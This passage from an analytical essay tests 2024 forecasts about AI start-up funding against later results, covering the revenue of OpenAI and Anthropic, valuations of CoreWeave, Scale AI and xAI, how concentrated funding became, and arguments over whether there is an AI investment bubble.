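Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 for access to a model and the cloud company keeps $20. A developer that counts the whole sale reports $100 in revenue and $20 in costs. One that counts only what it receives reports $80 in revenue. Either way, the developer has $80 to spend on computing. Comparing Anthropic's $68 billion, at the third quarter's pace, with OpenAI's $50 billion is therefore not enough to tell which company has more money coming in.

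The accounting explanation is plausible for October, especially as OpenAI also told investors that its annualized revenue had grown 77% in the third quarter, but it doesn't explain the November figure. At the end of that month, annualized revenue was still $50 billion, nearly 20% below OpenAI's internal outlook for the quarter, according to The News International's *OpenAI unveils l fourth-quarter internal revenue targets* (2026), which summarized a Wall Street Journal report. That implies an outlook of around $62 billion. If the September and November figures use the same measure, revenue had not grown for two months.

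Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, linked the news to OpenAI's latest model. The company responded by pointing to its advertising and cybersecurity businesses. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March, so it isn't about to run out of money, and its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said around the start of October that it was still very well capitalized. It was nevertheless in early talks that month to raise about $30 billion more.

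## Which of the predictions she reported came true, and is there a bubble?

The most specific forecast in Griffith's July 2024 article failed within six months. Kyle Stanford, a research analyst at PitchBook, thought that deals as large as xAI's $6 billion round were outliers and unlikely to recur in the second half of the year, according to the Deccan Herald reprint. He would have been right if no AI start-up had raised $6 billion or more between July and December. Three did, all in the last three months:

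- OpenAI announced a $6.6 billion round in October, at a post-money valuation of $157 billion.
- Databricks, which sells software for storing and analyzing data, raised $10 billion in December at a pre-money valuation of $52 billion, according to the Financial Times' *Big bets on AI point to venture capital industry’s shift*.
- xAI announced another $6 billion round, also in December.

The three rounds came to $22.6 billion, not much less than the $27.1 billion that all American AI start-ups had raised in the quarter Griffith was writing about. Databricks is older than the AI laboratories and sells a more conventional product, but the forecast is still wrong without it. Its round also suggests how much money was available, since investors offered Databricks $19 billion when it had set out to raise $3 billion to $4 billion.

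Stanford said of such deals, "That can't happen forever." He gave no deadline, so nothing that has happened since can prove him wrong, though OpenAI's round in early 2026 was about 20 times the size of xAI's.

He also thought that competition from big technology companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, might make it harder for AI start-ups to raise enormous sums. The leading start-ups kept raising them, largely because the tech giants invested in them. Amazon put another $4 billion into Anthropic in November 2024. In February 2026 Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank led a $110 billion investment in OpenAI, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startups Raised $221 Billion in Q1*. Stanford's view fits less prominent start-ups better. Inflection and Adept had already lost their leaders to Microsoft and Amazon when Griffith's article appeared, and Character.AI's founders returned to Google a month later.

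### Extinction and reawakening

Tom Loverro's 2023 warning of a "mass extinction event" included no number, so it is hard to judge whether it came true. Many start-ups did fail. In December 2023, Griffith reported that, by PitchBook's count, about 3,200 American venture-backed companies had gone out of business that year after raising a combined $27.2 billion.

Many other start-ups stayed in business without recovering, and put off raising money to keep their old valuations. The Financial Times reported in December 2024 that private companies valued at $1 billion or more were together worth about $2.5 trillion on paper. Loverro was right that start-ups would struggle, but "extinction" is too strong a word.

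His "Great Reawakening" of July 2024 is easier to check. Dominguez (2026) reports in *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* that venture funding worldwide reached $698 billion in the first nine months of 2026, while the number of deals fell 23%. AI took 82.7% of the $515.8 billion invested in the United States. That leaves about $89 billion for start-ups outside AI, or $30 billion a quarter, compared with about $29 billion in the quarter Griffith described in July 2024.

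Loverro was right about the AI boom, but most start-ups weren't part of it. If the two counts are comparable, funding outside AI has hardly changed in two years, while AI funding has grown more than fivefold. Some of that gap may come from labels, since a software company that adds AI to its product can then be counted as an AI company.

### What became of CoreWeave, Scale AI and xAI

All three companies that Griffith picked out in 2024 later got a higher price, though in very different kinds of deals.

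| Company | Valuation, May 2024 ($bn) | Later price ($bn) | Multiple | Who set the later price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | 19 | about 23 | 1.2 | Stock-market investors, March 2025 |
| Scale AI | 13.8 | about 29 | 2.1 | Meta, June 2025 |
| xAI | 24 | 250 | 10.4 | SpaceX, February 2026 |

CoreWeave faced the toughest test because it had to sell its shares to the public. It sought $47 to $55 a share but sold them at $40. The share price then more than quadrupled within three months, but by the end of 2025 it had fallen by more than half from its peak.

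CoreWeave also depended heavily on Nvidia. According to S&P Global (2025), Nvidia was its investor, customer and chip supplier, and agreed to pay for computing power that CoreWeave couldn't sell to others. That agreement makes CoreWeave's revenue safer, but makes it harder to tell how much of the demand comes from people who want to use AI.

Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run Meta's AI work. As with Character.AI, the price covered hiring as well as a stake in the business. Scale AI's investors doubled their money, but Meta might have paid much less for the same shares if it had not also been hiring Wang.

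xAI's price is the highest and the least informative. James (2026), in *GenAI funding falls in Q2 2026*, gives $250 billion for the purchase by SpaceX, but Elon Musk ran both companies and SpaceX paid in its own shares. No outside bidder had to find $250 billion. Nor did the investors of May 2024 make ten times their money. Part of xAI's value came from the cash of later investors, and part came from the social network X, which xAI had bought with newly issued shares.

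### How much of the money went to a few companies

PitchBook counted about $209 billion of venture investment in American start-ups in 2024, of which 46% went to AI companies. The OpenAI, Databricks and xAI rounds at the end of the year made up about 11% of the total. KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q1 2026* reports $267.2 billion of venture investment in the United States in the first three months of 2026, more than PitchBook's total for all of 2024. Even without OpenAI's $122 billion, the quarter would have set a record.

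Crunchbase counted $297 billion worldwide in that quarter, and four companies took $186 billion (63%) of it. CryptoRank's *Q1 2026 Shatters Venture Funding Records* lists them as OpenAI ($120 billion), Anthropic ($30 billion), xAI ($20 billion) and the driverless-taxi company Waymo ($16 billion). The other 6,000 or so start-ups shared $111 billion, an average of about $18.5 million each. Funding was even more concentrated in February, when three companies took 83% of the month's $189 billion, as Lazarus (2026) reported in *February was the biggest month in venture history*.

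These totals include money that investors have promised but not yet paid. Axios' *Venture capital is not what it was* (2026) reports that PitchBook counted all of OpenAI's $122 billion, although OpenAI had received only a small part of it by April and might never get all of Amazon's share. Investors usually pay such large sums in installments, some of which can depend on conditions that the company has yet to meet.

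Some companies also raised money because it was available. Late in 2025 Lucas Swisher of Coatue, an investor in OpenAI, advised start-ups to "build a fortress balance sheet" because 2026 might bring something unexpected. PYMNTS's *AI Firms Build $150B Funding Fortress* quotes this advice from the Financial Times. A record round can therefore be a sign of worry as well as confidence, since a company that expects investors to stop funding it has reason to raise money early.

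AI funding fell from $242 billion in that first quarter to an estimated $143.5 billion in the second and $102 billion in the third, according to Crunchbase figures that AIAIAI.FYI collects. AI's share of all venture funding also fell, from about 80% to almost two thirds, according to International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026). But even at the third quarter's pace, AI companies would raise $408 billion in a year, nearly twice the $211 billion they raised in 2025.

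One or two deals can account for most of a fall like this. James reported that S&P's narrower count, which covers funding for generative AI companies, was about $70 billion in the second quarter, half of the first quarter's total. Anthropic raised $65 billion of that, and the other 17 deals totaled about $5 billion. Now that Anthropic has listed on the Nasdaq, any shares it sells there won't count as venture funding. Private funding could therefore keep falling even if AI companies raise as much as ever.

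### A market bigger than the smartphone's

Griffith also reported in July 2024 that prominent investors and executives expected the market for AI to outgrow those for the smartphone, the personal computer, social media and the internet. She didn't name them. She also gave no date or dollar figure, so the prediction can't be proved wrong unless somebody sets a deadline and defines its terms.

One possible test is whether customers spend more on AI than on smartphones in an agreed year, such as 2035. Smartphone sales exceed $400 billion a year. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI together were taking in money at a rate of roughly $118 billion a year, so AI could plausibly pass smartphones well before 2035. Comparing AI with the internet is much harder, because nearly everything people buy online could count as internet spending.

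The test should include only what the final customers pay. Suppose a customer pays a start-up $20, the start-up pays a laboratory $5 of that to use its model, and the laboratory pays a computing provider $3 of the $5. The customer has spent $20, but the three companies' sales add up to $28.

Some forecasts are too large to be useful. DSHR's Blog (2026), which takes a very skeptical view of AI companies, compares one market estimate of $28.5 trillion with the annual output of the United States economy, nearly $32 trillion. Business software makes up $22.7 trillion of the estimate. For the market to reach that size, businesses would have to pay AI companies much of what they now spend on wages, or the economy would have to grow enormously.

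Even if the investors are right about the market, they may have paid too much. The internet became at least as important as its promoters promised in 1999, but many people who bought internet shares that year lost most of their money.

### The case for a bubble and the case against

Griffith didn't use the word "bubble" in the July 2024 article. In her December 2025 article on Lightspeed, Ravi Mhatre was asked whether there is a bubble and pointed to the substance behind the hype. That is a good reason to think AI is useful, but whether there is a bubble depends on price. Mhatre also wanted money from the people who had asked him, so it would have been hard for him to say yes.

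Her February 2025 article on start-ups with tiny staffs is less directly relevant. If companies like Gamma can become profitable on very little funding, venture firms with billions to invest have few places to put the money except the AI labs, and that bids up the labs' valuations.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, makes a strong case for a bubble in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026). He argues that the laboratories use very similar techniques and data, so none of them can keep a lead for long and they have to compete on price. That leaves them too little money to pay for the next, more expensive model. He says Anthropic's Claude 5.5 family reportedly cost $10 billion to develop.

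The companies' own figures give some support for this. Price cuts and discounts slowed Anthropic's revenue growth in the third quarter, and its operating margin fell. But Marcus first asked in August 2023 whether generative AI would be a "dud", and he looks wrong about its usefulness, since customers now pay for it at a rate of more than $100 billion a year. His argument about profits is much stronger, though Anthropic's operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 is some evidence against it.

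Another worry is that some of the demand is circular. In 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, which was to spend the money on Nvidia's chips. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a laboratory, which spends it all on the chip maker's products. The chip maker reports $10 billion in sales and the laboratory reports a $10 billion round, so both look more valuable, though no outside customer has paid anything. This reminded S&P Global of the dot-com bubble, when Cisco lent customers money to buy its network equipment. Circular deals work out well if the laboratory later earns enough from its users, but otherwise the chip maker loses a customer and its investment at once.

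Valuations are hardest to defend for companies with little revenue. According to The Economist's *Tech giants, investor spending on AI verging on unhinged*, the search start-up Perplexity reportedly had revenue of $34 million in a year and then raised money at a valuation of about $14 billion, more than 400 times that revenue. Its revenue would have had to grow twentyfold to bring that multiple down to the one investors paid for Anthropic in May 2026. Seattle investors interviewed for GeekWire's *Is there an AI bubble?* also saw the clearest excess in young private companies, though they called the market as a whole far from broken.

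The best argument against a bubble is revenue growth. Terrence Rohan of the venture firm Otherwise Fund told Fortune that the growth of some AI start-ups' revenue was "without precedent", and fast growth can soon make a high price look ordinary. In May 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, about 20 times its annualized revenue. At the third quarter's pace of $68 billion a year, that valuation was about 14 times revenue.

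But the argument works only while the growth lasts. OpenAI's last valuation of $852 billion was about 17 times its annualized revenue in September and still was in November, because its revenue had stopped growing. Investors paid 17 times revenue for Databricks in 2024, when it was growing by 60% a year. That price would be very hard to justify for a company that has stopped growing.

Some investors accept that there is a bubble and welcome it. At a conference in December 2025, Steve Jang of Kindred Ventures and Cathy Gao of Sapphire Ventures argued that a bubble might be exactly what AI needs, according to Fortune (2025). On this view, investors overpay for something useful, as they did for fiber-optic cables in the 1990s, and everyone else gets to use it cheaply after the crash. Thornhill (2025), in *AI’s double bubble trouble*, doubts that a "good" industrial bubble can be separated from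 a "bad" speculative one and thinks AI probably has both. Chips also go out of date within years, whereas cables last for decades, so a crash in AI might leave less behind. Even if the industry benefited, investors such as pension funds would still have lost their money.

On this evidence, some small companies' valuations already look like bubble prices. Anthropic's valuation doesn't, as long as its revenue keeps growing quickly. Whether OpenAI's does depends on whether the company starts growing again.

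### The share falls of autumn 2026

On November 5, 2026, the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% to 24,315, about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported. Reuters called it tech stocks' "darkest day in a year" and said investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data center construction. Chip stocks did worse, losing a quarter of their value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. After another fall on December 4, Xinhua put the Nasdaq at 24,187, almost the same as a month earlier.

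Whether this counts as a burst depends on the definition. *Is the AI industry in a bubble?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests choosing a group of companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Google and saying in advance how far their shares must fall and for how long. A fall of 20% lasting three months would be a reasonable threshold. The Nasdaq hasn't fallen that far. The chip stocks have, but they haven't yet stayed down for three months.

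Falling public prices affect private ones, but slowly. Suppose a start-up has $1 billion in revenue and a valuation of $20 billion because similar listed companies trade at 20 times revenue. If those companies fall to 15 times revenue, the start-up is worth about $15 billion, but its official valuation stays at $20 billion until it next raises money. If its revenue has grown by a third in the meantime, the new round can value it at $20 billion again. Nobody reports a fall, although investors now pay a quarter less for each dollar of revenue.

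The fall can also reduce the money available to venture firms. Suppose a pension fund holds $80 billion in listed shares and $20 billion in private companies, and its rules limit private companies to 20% of the total. If the listed shares lose 12%, the total shrinks and private companies make up 22% of it, even though their value hasn't changed. The pension fund then has to turn down venture firms seeking money, whatever it thinks of AI.

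A fall in public share prices can't show that private investors overpaid, because share prices fall for many reasons, some of which have little to do with an AI laboratory's prospects. Cheaper chips would be bad for Nvidia's shareholders but good for a laboratory that buys them, while a shortage of data centers would hurt both. Evans (2026) described an odd mixture of fears in February, when investors sold shares in software and property-services companies because AI might replace them, while also worrying that spending on AI wouldn't pay off. A fall caused by the first fear suggests, if anything, that investors have confidence in the laboratories.

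Private investors were still paying high prices in early December. A week after the November sell-off, Newcomer and Bessemer Venture Partners' *The AI 100* (2026) put the combined value of the 100 private AI companies it ranked at around $3.5 trillion. Anthropic and OpenAI made up just over half of that, if the ranking used their last post-money valuations. Fal, another company on the list, had closed a $1.3 billion round at the start of the month.

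At the beginning of December, Discovery Loop, a start-up founded by the former Google chief scientist Jeff Dean and other senior Google employees, announced a seed round of $1.2 billion, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*. Radical Ventures, the Toronto firm whose backers had called it in alarm about DeepSeek, led the round. The round was nearly as large as the $1.37 billion that PitchBook had counted for all of generative AI in 2022. But investors often agree on the price of such a round weeks before the announcement, so it may be weak evidence of how they reacted to the sell-off.
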